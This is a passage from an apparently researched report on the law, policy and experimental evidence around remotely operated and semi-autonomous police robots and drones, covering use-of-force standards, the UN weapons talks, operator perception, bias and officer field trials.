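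Heyns discussed remote and autonomous weapons in a second United Nations report, to the General Assembly in August 2014. He argued that technology that helps police moderate force also brings "heightened responsibility" for how they use it. He doubted that remote-controlled weapons should be as readily accepted in policing as in war. Police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances and intentions, and unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone.

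Police robots also can't do much for someone they have injured, although Principle 5 requires medical aid at the earliest possible moment. Heyns told a General Assembly committee that an armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", according to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*. He also thought that using such machines, even with less-lethal weapons, could insult people's dignity, and gave the example of a robot sent against striking miners.

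Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, argues that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing. Where people keep meaningful control of a machine, he would hold them to higher standards of responsibility because they have more control over the force. This goes further than American law, which gives officers latitude because of the pressure they are under. Removing that pressure only removes an excuse under American law, while Heyns says that better control creates a duty.

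Peter Asaro (2016), in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, argues that American laws and policies fall short of international standards on police use of force at every level, for example by letting police use force just to make people obey lawful orders. In his view, a designer who built those rules into a police robot would be helping to violate human rights.

### Why the talks on autonomous weapons leave policing out

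Campaigners have spent more than a decade seeking a treaty on "killer robots", but even a strong one might not cover the police. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and are mainly about international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. As Anews explains, that law requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Police are not at war, so human-rights law and national law govern what they may do.

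Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* notes that human-rights law is generally stricter than humanitarian law. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* adds that humanitarian law would never be the only law on autonomous weapons, and in many cases would not be the main one. Another reason most police robots fall outside the talks on autonomous weapons is that the delegates are discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while an officer steers nearly every police robot that could hurt someone.

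In November 2026, the convention's states agreed to a two-year extension. A treaty is still possible because the expert group doing the work can recommend a binding protocol, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters, according to Anews. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed tougher limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian and Associated Press reports. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to block the proposal.

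In his second 2014 report, Heyns asked for a separate UN expert group on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems in policing, and for human-rights and disarmament bodies to work together. The weapons talks will probably not produce rules for police robots any time soon.

### The same force, or less reason for it?

Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in robotics, saw little difference between the Dallas robot and a police sniper. "No court would find a legal problem here," he told PoliceOne (2016). When someone is an ongoing lethal danger, he said, officers have no obligation to endanger themselves.

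Matt Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, also argues that an officer who enters the command to detonate a bomb is in the same legal position as one who pulls a trigger, and that departments should have one policy on lethal force for both. Even Stanley, whose organisation wants to keep armed robots rare, accepts that the choice of weapon generally makes no legal difference, except for weapons that cause shocking suffering or are so unreliable that they are likely to harm bystanders.

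Joh objects that the usual standards assume an officer who fears for her life or safety. If the law treats a robot as mere property, she writes, it should not be allowed to defend itself against a human attacker. Asaro likewise argues that a robot has no right of self-defence, so it could use violent force only when a person is under threat. He is writing about autonomous robots, but the argument also applies to one that an officer steers, because a suspect who shoots it still hurts nobody.

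Isaacs and colleagues generalize the dispute by distinguishing rules that restrict police from rules that give them extra powers because their work is dangerous. Restrictions, such as the requirement of a warrant to search a home, should usually apply to robots too, since an unjustified search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out. The extra powers are different. For example, an officer who has stopped someone on reasonable suspicion may pat down his clothes for weapons to protect herself, but a robot has little need of that power.

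The two sides mostly disagree about which danger to count. Calo counts the danger officers would face if they went in, while Joh and Asaro count the danger to people where they actually are. The Dallas police chief relied on the first kind when he said other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. Asaro asked why the robot could not have set off tear gas instead of a bomb, according to Stanford CIS's *Using remote-controlled robot to kill suspect may be a first*.

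Calo is right that officers don't have to walk into gunfire, but that does not mean they may kill a man to avoid going in after him when nobody has to. The danger of going in can justify force only if someone has to go in, or if leaving the man where he is would endanger somebody.

Scherer's version of the usual policy leads to nearly the same conclusion. It allows lethal force when officers reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury to an officer or a member of the public. If no officer is at risk, only a threat to the public can justify lethal force. Applying the same standard to a robot can therefore give a stricter result, without any new law. The remaining dispute is over how much deference an operator who is not in danger deserves when she makes a mistake. Joh's argument is stronger here, because fear and haste were the main reasons for the deference.

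### Would safe officers use more force or less?

Critics worry most that police will use force more readily when it puts officers at little risk. Scherer draws an analogy with military drones, arguing that commanders think carefully before they send pilots into danger and presumably hesitate less when no pilot is on board. Joh, in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*, raises the same concern about policing. Stanley expects more overuse of Tasers and tear gas than of lethal weapons, because police see less at stake in using them. A Common Dreams (2022) opinion piece calls overuse "inevitable".

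Welinder's *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* argues the opposite, that the threat is less immediate when a robot confronts an armed suspect, so police have less need to kill him. In 2014, Albuquerque police used a robot to release a chemical irritant in a motel room where a man had barricaded himself with a gun, and he surrendered. Isaacs and colleagues add that a robot could get close enough to an armed suspect to use a Taser, which is often too dangerous for an officer.

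An essay on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva replies that the operator is still a human in a stressful situation, and that people may find it easier to cause harm from a distance. It cites thought experiments in which people were more willing to kill one person to save five by flipping a switch than by pushing him. A reader answered that the participants in those experiments were not in danger. An officer on the scene may feel that she has to shoot before the suspect does, and a robot removes that pressure.

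Both predictions could come true, because Welinder's is about how each confrontation ends and the critics' is about how often police use force overall. Suppose a department has 20 armed standoffs a year and uses force in half of them. It buys armed robots, and the chance of force in each confrontation falls from one half to one quarter. But because the robots make confrontations much safer for officers, commanders send them to 100 incidents a year, including many they would once have settled by waiting. The department goes from 10 uses of force a year to 25. Deaths might still fall if the robots mostly use irritants where officers would have fired guns.

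The Albuquerque case supports Welinder if the alternative was a gunfight, but it supports the critics if the alternative was two more hours of talking. "Inevitable" is too strong either way. According to the Policing Project, American police did not use lethal force by robot again in the years after Dallas, though they had few robots designed for it.

The legal dispute affects which prediction is more likely. If courts take the officer's safety into account, police do not gain more legal justification for force just because they have more opportunities to use it. If courts ignore the officer's safety, the main restraint is the department's policy. In a radio interview that Scherer quotes, Calo said the time to get nervous is when police use of robots becomes routine.

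### A man alone, and a man with a hostage

Suppose a man is alone in a house with a pistol and says he will shoot any officer who comes in. Police have moved the neighbours out and are behind cover. They send in a robot armed with a gun and an irritant spray. The man points his pistol at it.

An officer standing in the robot's place could lawfully shoot the suspect under *Garner* or Principle 9 of the Basic Principles. The robot's operator cannot rely on the same threat, because the worst the suspect can do in the next few seconds is break the robot, so the Basic Principles would not let her kill him.

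Whether police may use the irritant is less clear. Principle 4 allows force if other means have failed or offer no promise of working, and police have a legitimate reason to arrest a man who threatens to kill people. But Heyns requires a threat within seconds, and read strictly, that would rule out even the spray while the man cannot reach anyone. Heyns also warns that gas can build up in confined spaces and kill.

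American law gives a less certain answer. Police could argue that the man remained a lethal danger while he held the pistol, and as the Duck of Minerva essay notes, the law requires force to be reasonable, not minimal. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the whole encounter, not only the moment of the threat. That helps the man, since a court can take into account that the officers were behind cover and chose to send in the robot. But the Court did not decide how much it should count against officers if they helped create the danger.

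The officers must also be able to withdraw. If one of them is wounded in the garden, in view of the suspect's window, she is still in danger, however safe the operator is. If he could slip out of the back door and reach the neighbours, waiting puts them at risk. Asaro points out that lethal force makes no sense if the suspect turns the pistol on himself.

Now suppose he is holding the pistol to his sister's head. Moving the officers back would not protect her, and she may die if they wait. *Garner* covers threats to "others", and Principle 9 covers the defence of others. If police could lawfully use a sniper, they could in principle use the robot's gun on the same terms, so Calo's comparison works here. Joh's and Asaro's point about self-defence does not rule this out, because the force would protect a person, not the machine.

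The operator may now have only a second to decide, so she regains some of the allowance for split-second judgments, but not the allowance for fear of her own death. She also has fewer weapons to choose from than when the man was alone. An explosive would probably kill the sister too, and the spray would hit them both and might make him pull the trigger. That leaves the gun, which she should not fire unless she can tell the two of them apart on her screen.

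## Experiments on what remote operators perceive and decide

Before firing past a hostage, a robot operator has to tell two people apart on a screen, and experiments can measure how well people perform such tasks. No published experiment appears to compare how the same officers decide about force in person and through a robot. Researchers have instead tested parts of the problem, such as how people search a building through a camera, whether remoteness makes them more willing to kill, and how a warning changes an officer's decision to shoot. Most participants were students, or officers in simulators who imagined themselves on the scene, so some results apply to robot operators much better than others.

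### Seeing through the robot

Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard model, which treats these as three levels. For example, an operator first perceives a dark object in a man's hand, then understands that it is a knife and that he is angry with the woman behind him, and finally anticipates that he will turn round. If she gets the first level wrong, she will probably get the other two wrong as well.

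A robot's camera narrows the operator's view. An officer in a doorway sees sharply only within about two degrees (Heusler and Sutter, 2022, *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*), but she can glance elsewhere in an instant, and she can notice movement in her peripheral vision and look toward it. The camera gives a remote operator no such peripheral view. To see what is beside the robot, she must turn its camera or body and remember what was in front of it.

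Steering adds to the operator's load. *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness* (Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues, 2017) describes the "tank control" that most remotely driven ground robots used at the time. The operator had to keep track of the camera's angle relative to the robot and the robot's angle relative to the room. If she forgot that the camera was pointing left and pushed the stick forward, the robot drove somewhere she was not looking. In an alternative borrowed from video games, she steers the camera and the robot's body follows.

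A delayed link means the operator sees the scene late, and her commands then take time to reach the robot. People who steer with a noticeable delay tend to move a little, stop, and wait to see the result before moving again. This works around still objects such as rubble, but less well around people, who can move during the delay. If the picture and the command together take half a second, a man walking at about 1.4 metres a second will be 70 centimetres from where the operator saw him when the robot acts.

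Depth is also hard to judge through a single camera. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), participants steered one robot nearby and another about 10,000 kilometres away. The distant robot felt less responsive to them, and two participants said they felt less in control because depth was hard to judge through the video. This is weak evidence, because it rests on two people's impressions rather than a count of errors. But the problem is especially serious for a police operator, who may have to judge whether a man with a knife is one metre from his sister or three.

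Sound quality is also poor. A single microphone near the floor picks up the robot's motors along with the room, and the operator cannot tell which direction a voice came from. She may hear someone shout "I'm coming out" without knowing which of two people said it.

Operators need time to compensate for all this. Parasuraman and colleagues cite earlier research in which rescue-robot operators spent up to 49% of a mission improving their situation awareness. Those robots are now old, and better cameras and self-balancing legs have presumably lowered the figure, but it still gives an idea of how much attention operators can spend working out where they are.

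Operators must also pay attention to the radio link. Parasuraman and colleagues put directional antennas on the corners of a small robot and used them to estimate which way it should move for a stronger signal. A coloured border around the video showed the operator the estimate, with green towards a better signal and red towards a worse one. In eight test drives averaging about nine minutes, the estimate was right 78% of the time. Volunteers then searched an unfamiliar maze for symbols, using either this border or an ordinary signal bar. With the border, they found more symbols and abandoned fewer missions because of connection problems.

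This result should apply fairly well to police robots, because concrete walls weaken their signals as they do those of rescue robots. An operator who can see that the next room has no signal can stop the robot at the door. The search task applies less well, since it used symbols on a wall, while a suspect can move, hide or throw a blanket over the camera.

### Freezing the scene to find out what the operator knows

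Researchers need to measure situation awareness separately from how well the mission went, because an operator can succeed by luck. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for pilots.

The experimenter runs a simulation and freezes it at moments the participant cannot predict. The screens go blank. The participant then answers questions about the situation as it was at that instant, and the experimenter compares the answers with a record of what was really there before restarting the simulation. In a police exercise, the questions might be:

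- How many people are in the room, and what is in the man's left hand? (perceiving)
- Can he reach his sister from where he is standing? (understanding)
- If he leaves the room, which door will he use? (anticipating)

Ruan and colleagues also mention the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, which asks participants to rate their own awareness. It is easier to run than SAGAT, but an operator who has mistaken a phone for a knife may rate her awareness highly, whereas SAGAT would reveal the mistake. A trainer who also asks how sure the operator is of each answer can identify confident wrong answers, which are the most dangerous.

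SAGAT cannot be used in a real siege, because the action has to be frozen for questions. The interruptions may also disturb the task, and participants start to watch for whatever the last questions covered. Still, any department that can put an actor in a training house can use it to test a robot operator, and could ask an officer standing in the doorway the same questions. The difference between their scores would show how much the operator misses by seeing that house through that camera.

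### Does remoteness make it easier to kill?

Critics of armed police robots expect officers to use more force when they are far away and safe. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, tested part of this idea in 2017 with ladybugs. He chose them "because everyone likes ladybugs", according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017).

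Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which researchers told 317 students that they were testing an insect-killing machine. Each student had ten ladybirds in capsules on a conveyor belt and had to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room by video call, and half of those believed it was on the other side of the country. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

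Students in another room killed more ladybirds than students beside the machine. Believing that the machine was across the country made no significant further difference. If the same holds for police, an officer in a van around the corner may be about as psychologically remote as one in a control room across the city.

Rutchick's group repeated the experiment with 205 students and found a weaker effect on killing. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) report that remote students killed an average of 4.96 insects beyond the required two, compared with 4.37 for students in the same room. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.46, so it could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller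 one.

The effect on feelings was clearer. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, remote students averaged 5.06 and the others 5.91. Katz and colleagues argue that remote students felt further from the insects, so they were less upset and killed more. Their statistics fit this account, but they asked about emotions only after the killing. Students who had killed more ladybirds may have played down how much it bothered them. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the weaker emotions or the killing came first.

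The two experiments suggest that remoteness makes killing less unpleasant and may make people kill slightly more. Neither result is much of a guide to what a police officer would do. The students were killing ladybirds rather than people, and they had no training, no law to apply and no investigation to expect afterwards. The main argument for robots is that an officer out of reach has less need to shoot, which would reduce killing. The experiment could not test this because the insects threatened nobody in either room.

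Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, recorded the brain activity of 30 volunteers while virtual soldiers and civilians appeared in a desert on a screen. Half the volunteers had orders to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians, and the other half only had to spot the soldiers. Every volunteer saw some scenes from about two metres away and others from high above, as if from a drone.

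In the shooting group, brain signals associated with attention and arousal were weaker in the overhead view, but behaviour did not change. Participants took 546 milliseconds to shoot from close up and 552 from above, and made errors less than 4% of the time in both views. The signal that the researchers had first planned to use as a measure of inner conflict varied with distance, but just as much in the group that was only spotting soldiers, so it provides little evidence about reluctance to kill. Lower arousal might help a police operator if it means she is calmer, or hurt her performance if it means she is paying less attention.

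Armed drone operators do not seem indifferent to killing. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews, treats the idea that distance makes killing emotionally easy as a myth. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that physical removal does not reliably create moral distance, because operators may watch someone closely for a long time while being unable to help, and without the sense of permission that comes from being in danger themselves. Petras and colleagues cite a US Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12 to 17% for veterans of close combat. But the drone crews were not under fire, so their lower rate does not show that killing troubled them less.

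Evidence on public opinion is no stronger. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one attempt to replicate a 2018 work on whether drones make the public more willing to support military action. The attempt failed, with people supporting an attack equally whether they heard that it involved drones or ground troops.

Missing information may affect an operator's decisions more than distance does. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 2,204 people, over five experiments, whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy when a bystander would also die. Few said yes if the bystander was an innocent civilian. More than twice as many said yes if nobody knew who the bystander was, although an unknown person may well be an innocent civilian. The participants were only judging a story. But a robot's camera often shows people the operator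 can't identify, such as a shape behind a door or a pair of legs at the edge of the picture, and she may give them less weight than if she could see their faces.

To separate safety from poor information, researchers would need to vary them independently. Each officer could face the same actor in four arrangements, in random order:

| | Direct view | Robot's camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Actor can reach the officer | Standing in the room | In the room, watching a screen |
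| Actor cannot reach the officer | Behind protective glass | In a van |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of safety, and comparing the two columns the effect of the camera. Comparing only the officer in the room with the officer in the van, as a department would naturally try first, would mix the two effects.

### What time is worth

Because waiting to be sure could get them killed, officers sometimes shoot people who turn out to be holding a phone. Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, measured how little time officers have. An officer aimed at a suspect, whose gun pointed at the ground, and ordered him to drop it. The suspect either surrendered or tried to shoot. Suspects who tried to shoot needed an average of 360 milliseconds to raise the gun and fire, according to Heusler and Sutter, and officers needed 380 to fire back, so officers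 tended to fire second even though they were already aiming.

When nobody is in danger, a remote operator does not have to react before a man finishes drawing an object. She can wait and see what it is. This is the best experimental support for the view that an operator who is not in danger should get less allowance for mistakes.

When there is a hostage, reaction time matters again, and the operator's response takes longer than an officer's would. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and her command takes another 150 to reach the robot, a 380-millisecond response becomes 680. A man who already has a pistol against his sister's head needs less than 360 milliseconds to fire, so the operator cannot count on saving the sister by waiting for him to move before shooting.

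Even a little extra time can improve decisions. Taylor (2020), in *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, put 313 serving officers through a firearms simulator and varied where they pointed their guns before the suspect moved. Officers who held the muzzle lower made better decisions about whether to shoot and were only slightly slower against real threats. American Cop, a trade magazine, gives average times to fire of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.62 seconds from the highest muzzle position to the lowest, a difference of about a tenth of a second. A department could give robot operators the same kind of pause by requiring a separate step, such as lifting a cover, before they can trigger a spray.

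*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) helps explain why more time is useful. It models the decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. A person starts somewhere between "shoot" and "don't shoot", depending on what she already believes. What she sees then moves her towards one side or the other at some average rate, and she acts when she reaches a threshold. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which people given longer to respond set their thresholds further apart, so they gathered more evidence before deciding. When the researchers blurred the guns in the pictures, evidence built up more slowly.

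A poor robot camera has much the same effect as the blurring. In the model, weaker evidence makes decisions slower and more often wrong. An operator can regain accuracy by waiting for more evidence, but that takes still more time. An operator who is out of danger may therefore do as well as an officer in the room, despite her worse view, if she uses the time she has. If her commander hurries her, she has as little time as the officer and a worse view.

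Training has a more limited effect. Heusler and Sutter gave some of 60 German police cadets a 90-minute session on where to look, especially at a suspect's hands and hips, while others had ordinary firearms practice. All of them then faced a life-sized video of a suspect from six metres away, using live ammunition. The cadets trained in where to look improved more at shooting when the suspect drew a gun. When he drew a wallet or a passport, the groups did not differ considerably. A robot operator could learn to keep the camera on a suspect's hands, but this trial gives little reason to think that training alone would stop her mistaking a phone for a gun.

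### What a drone's report does to officers who arrive later

A drone sent to an emergency call usually arrives before officers do, and its operator tells them what she sees. Paul Taylor's experiment on radio dispatches, described in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), suggests that her report could matter a great deal even if the drone never comes near anyone.

In one experiment, more than 300 serving officers armed with laser guns heard a call about a possible trespasser, then faced a man on a large video screen who matched the description. He quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. Of the officers who heard only this call, 28% shot him. The share was 62% among officers who also heard an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun", and 6% among those who heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone. Taylor attributes the difference to confirmation bias,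 arguing that people under time pressure hold on to their first interpretation and overlook what contradicts it.

A simple calculation shows how good a drone operator's eyesight has to be. Suppose the man is always holding a phone, and the operator reports "gun" in a fraction *p* of such cases and "phone" in the rest. If officers respond as they did in Taylor's simulation, the share who shoot him is

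62*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 56*p* per cent.

This equals the 28% of officers who shot with no update when *p* is about 0.39. An operator who mistakes fewer than 39% of phones for guns would therefore reduce mistaken shootings overall. One who mistakes only one in fifty would lower the share of officers who shoot to about 7%, which is encouraging for drones. But when an operator does mistake a phone for a gun, the man holding it is more than twice as likely to be shot as if she had given no update.

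The calculation leaves out men who really have guns, but a study by Johnson and colleagues gives some idea of what happens to them. They showed 51 officers and 102 students photographs of men holding either handguns or harmless objects, and gave them 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half the pictures, participants received a message that the suspect was armed. They knew that this would usually but not always be true, and it was true 75% of the time.

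When the message was right, participants wrongly held fire 15.9% of the time. When it was wrong, they shot an unarmed man 20.2% of the time. With no message about a weapon, which in this experiment meant the man was probably unarmed, they shot 14.7% of the unarmed men but failed to shoot 22% of the armed ones. A reassuring report can therefore also lead to errors, because an officer who expects a phone may be slow to recognise a gun.

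The wrong warning raised mistaken shootings by about 5 percentage points in Johnson's experiment and by 34 in Taylor's simulation. The tasks differ enough to explain the gap. Johnson's participants saw the object in a still picture on repeated trials and had been told that the messages could be wrong. Taylor's officers heard one specific report about one man, which is closer to police work.

Taylor's experiment is the most directly applicable in this field because it used working officers and the kind of radio message a drone operator would send. Such messages are common in real shootings. Johnson and colleagues estimate from a Guardian database that officers had dispatch information in 64% of recorded shootings, and information about whether the person was armed in 55%. The officer who killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice in 2014 had heard that someone was pointing a gun at people, but Rice had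 an airsoft pistol.

Taylor did not test a report that admitted doubt, such as "something dark in his right hand, I can't tell what". In Chula Vista, officers can also watch the drone's video on their phones. The video might let them correct a bad report, or the report might lead them to see a gun in a dark smear.

### Checking a machine's suggestions

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, since the 1990s, often in pilots. They distinguish two kinds of error. A person may follow a wrong suggestion, as when an operator treats a man holding a phone as armed because the software outlined him that way. A person may also miss something because the machine did not flag it. If the software fails to outline a man with a real gun, the operator may miss the threat, and may not even look at him.

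The message in Johnson and colleagues' experiment resembles a software label in some ways. It appeared on a screen and was right three times in four, and participants knew it could be wrong. They still made more mistakes when it was wrong. But they thought of the message as information from a dispatcher, so the experiment cannot show whether people trust a machine more or less than a colleague.

How many wrong labels an operator catches will depend on the software, the picture and how busy she is, so a department has to measure it with its own equipment. It needs to count the wrong labels each operator rejects separately from the correct ones she accepts, because an operator who checks nothing can still score higher on overall accuracy than one who checks carefully. Suppose software labels 200 people as armed in a year and is wrong about 10 of them. An operator who approves every label without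 looking is right 190 times, or 95% of the time, but catches none of the mistakes. A careful operator who catches 8 of the mistakes but also rejects 10 correct labels is right 188 times, or 94% of the time.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have explored a proposal called variable autonomy for firefighting robots. The robot makes ordinary decisions itself and passes to a person those it identifies as morally sensitive, such as which victim to rescue first.

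The Delft paper *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports a focus group with five experts, not an experiment. The researchers asked how to measure meaningful human control in such a team. The experts thought situation awareness and performance could serve as objective measures of part of the tracing condition. They also thought a good outcome was not enough, because the level of control depends on the reasons behind that outcome. Verhagen and colleagues then proposed testing for control by running a simulation, recording the human's actions and answers during and after it, and interviewing them about their reasons.

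Police could use that test with hardly any changes. The variable autonomy is harder to adopt, because a robot that fails to recognise a moral decision will not refer it to an operator. Ruan and colleagues' robot shows how difficult this recognition is. It scores its surroundings for danger, radiation and signs of human activity, and combines the scores into a single number that could be used to alert an operator when a scene needs attention. It judges human activity by the belongings it finds, giving most weight to glasses, keys, phones and watches because people usually carry them, followed by caps, masks and wallets, and then laptops and backpacks.

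The score rose and fell sensibly at a mock disaster site. But Ruan and colleagues chose the categories and weights by judgement, and their examples don't include cues like a child's shoes in the hall, which an officer would understand at once. Software like this could reasonably draw an operator's attention to something she has missed, but a low score is no reason for her to stop looking.

### What a robot does to the person it confronts

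A robot also changes the behaviour of the person in front of it. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested this in a simulated school shooting with 150 men from a university (average age 23.5). They wore virtual-reality headsets and played a gunman in a copy of Columbine High School, trying to shoot as many simulated people as possible in five minutes.

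Two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the gunman's way without anyone steering them. An aggressive robot raced to where software predicted he would be in five seconds, while a passive one followed five metres behind him. Some robots did nothing else, some had a siren and flashing lights, and some also released smoke. Each arrangement in the table had about 30 participants.

| Robot's approach | Distraction | Average victims | Share of gaze on the robot |
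|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | None | 35.2 | – |
| Aggressive | The robot itself | 32.1 | 9.6% |
| Aggressive | Siren and lights | 29.2 | 12.9% |
| Passive | Siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | 3.5% |
| Aggressive | Siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | 10.1% |

The best arrangement cut the number of victims by 46.6%. Adding a siren and lights to an aggressive robot made no significant difference to the number of victims, although participants looked at the robot more. Adding smoke then cut victims by another 35.6%, though participants looked at the robot no more than before. The passive robot with smoke drew the least attention but still led to fewer victims than the aggressive one with only a siren and lights. The robots seem to have saved simulated lives mainly because the smoke made it hard to see, and much less because they were distracting.

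McClurg reports that earlier volunteers in the same kind of simulation matched real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. That supports using the simulation to model shooting, but not to model how a real gunman would react to a robot. The simulated robots were also more capable than real ones, since they could move 30% faster than the participant walked, always knew where he was from the school's cameras, and had no sensor errors or delays. McClurg leaves it to later work to study a gunman who learns to ignore the robot or destroys it.

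The study offers even less guidance for an ordinary barricade. The participants had orders to keep killing, whereas police usually want a frightened or angry man to calm down and come out. A robot that rushes at him with a siren could have the opposite effect. McClurg reviews research on whether people obey robots, and the results are mixed. In one experiment, people protested more when a robot told them to continue a tedious task than when a human did. In another, they were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot gave. Some studies found that people complied more with a robot that had more authority, while others found that they complied less. A negotiator can't learn from this research whether a man with a knife would rather talk to a legged robot with a loudspeaker or to a person behind a shield.

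Even in a school shooting, smoke has drawbacks that the victim count doesn't measure. Pupils have to find their way out through it, and arriving officers have to tell a gunman from a pupil. McClurg lists the effect on evacuation as something still to measure.

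## Trials and interviews with police officers who operate robots

Researchers have lent robots to working officers, given them staged tasks and interviewed them to learn what police do with a robot once they own one. Experiments with students and simulators show little about this. The groups of officers are small, from two to a few dozen.

### A camera robot on a SWAT team

In December 2006, researchers lent a PackBot Scout, a small tracked robot with ordinary and infrared cameras, to one of the eight teams in Stockholm's SWAT unit. The team had one day of training and appointed two operators. *Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies*, by Lundberg and Christensen, describes how the team used the robot over the next five months.

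The officers took the robot on missions that involved at least five of them, about half of all missions. On smaller missions, they felt they could not spare anyone from other work to operate it.

The officers used the robot on only one real mission, for a suspected bomb on a staircase outside an apartment. It let them watch the object from a distance until the bomb squad came, and then watch the technician work. From this single use, Lundberg and Christensen estimated that the whole unit could use a robot about 20 times a year. The robot had been available only about 10% of the time, so one use in five months suggests roughly ten over the same period if every team had always had it. One operator guessed that the unit would use it about once a week. A single mission is too little evidence to choose between these figures.

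The operators thought the robot would be most useful in negotiations. It could take a phone to a suspect, deliver food or cigarettes, and collect his weapon if he surrendered. Its camera would show how agitated he was, what weapons he had and whether he had hostages. But the operators noticed immediately that they could not talk to anyone through it. They also suggested leaving it to watch a door for hours, which would require motion detection because people cannot reliably watch a screen for that long.

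The officers did not think the robot suited an assault, because it was slow and could do nothing to a suspect. They had no interest in arming it with lethal weapons, although soldiers in the researchers' earlier trials had been keen on the idea. Less-lethal force appealed to them more. The researchers had added a siren of 123 to 127 decibels, which the officers liked because it was milder than a shock grenade. In a test, an officer playing a hostage taker managed to shoot at the police despite the noise. The officers also worried that a suspect could seize tear gas from the robot, and one suggestion was to let it defend itself with electric shocks. Joh and Asaro argue that the law should not allow such use of force to protect a machine.

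The operators did not expect the robot to make them much safer. They said commanders usually acted to protect suspects and bystanders long before the officers felt in danger. For this team, the robot's main value was in reaching and observing a suspect, but both operators rated night-vision goggles as more useful.

Lundberg and Christensen acknowledge that SWAT officers may play down danger. When the researchers handed over the robot, they interviewed the unit's chief and a member of its training and development team. But their account of how the robot performed comes from 45-minute interviews with each of its two operators, who worked on the same team. The researchers had a short police report on the bomb mission but did not watch the team use the robot.

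### A robot that explores and asks for help

The PackBot went only where an operator drove it. In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*, Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues (2024) let a Spot robot dog do more by itself. They fitted it with an arm, extra sensors and software that let it explore a building. They wanted to make it safer to inspect illegal drug labs, which can contain toxic or explosive chemicals and sometimes suspects.

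As the robot walks, the software builds a map by adding a point whenever the robot is more than two metres from the nearest existing one. At each point, it compares what the robot has detected with rules that the researchers wrote beforehand:

- If open floor leads to an unexplored area, go there.
- If there is a closed door, open it.
- If there is a person or a container, ask the operator to take over.

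The software chooses where the robot goes next by giving each unexplored place a reward, subtracting a penalty for getting there, and picking the place with the highest score. The operator can leave all this to the robot, choose its destination, order a single action or drive it directly. For delicate work, she wears a virtual-reality headset, moves the robot's arm with a hand controller and steers the robot with her feet.

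Four Dutch officers who find and dismantle drug labs tried the system in a mock lab of about 15 by 20 metres. They supervised the robot while it searched for three hazards. They took control of it twice to handle a bottle representing a toxic chemical and put it in a waste box.

The officers liked being able to choose how much the robot did, and trusted it more because they could take control. Some automatic functions helped even when the officers were driving the robot themselves. Marks on the map showed them rooms they had missed, and the robot could walk on its own back to the start or to the next unexplored area. If the connection became unreliable, they could rely on the robot to return to where the signal worked.

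Letting the robot explore first and taking over later was a big change from how the officers normally used robots. They felt more comfortable with "teleoperation first, autonomy second". This may be because an officer who drives the robot through a building learns the layout as she goes. If she takes over only when the robot finds something, she may have to work out where the robot is while she is already dealing with a chemical or a person.

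The handover also depends on the robot recognising what it has found. If it mistakes a person under a blanket for furniture, it will not call the operator. The rule about doors is also a problem in homes. A closed door in a drug lab is mostly an obstacle, but opening a bedroom door can invade someone's privacy, which the software's reward for exploring does not take into account. Police could fix this by making the robot get the operator's approval before it opens any door.

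The officers' comments are useful for designing such a system but do not show that it works in a real raid. The officers had five minutes of instruction, the control station was in the same room as the robot, and the door to the mock lab's separate room was already open. Meijer and colleagues report what the officers said, but not how long they took or how many mistakes they made.

### What officers want from several robots

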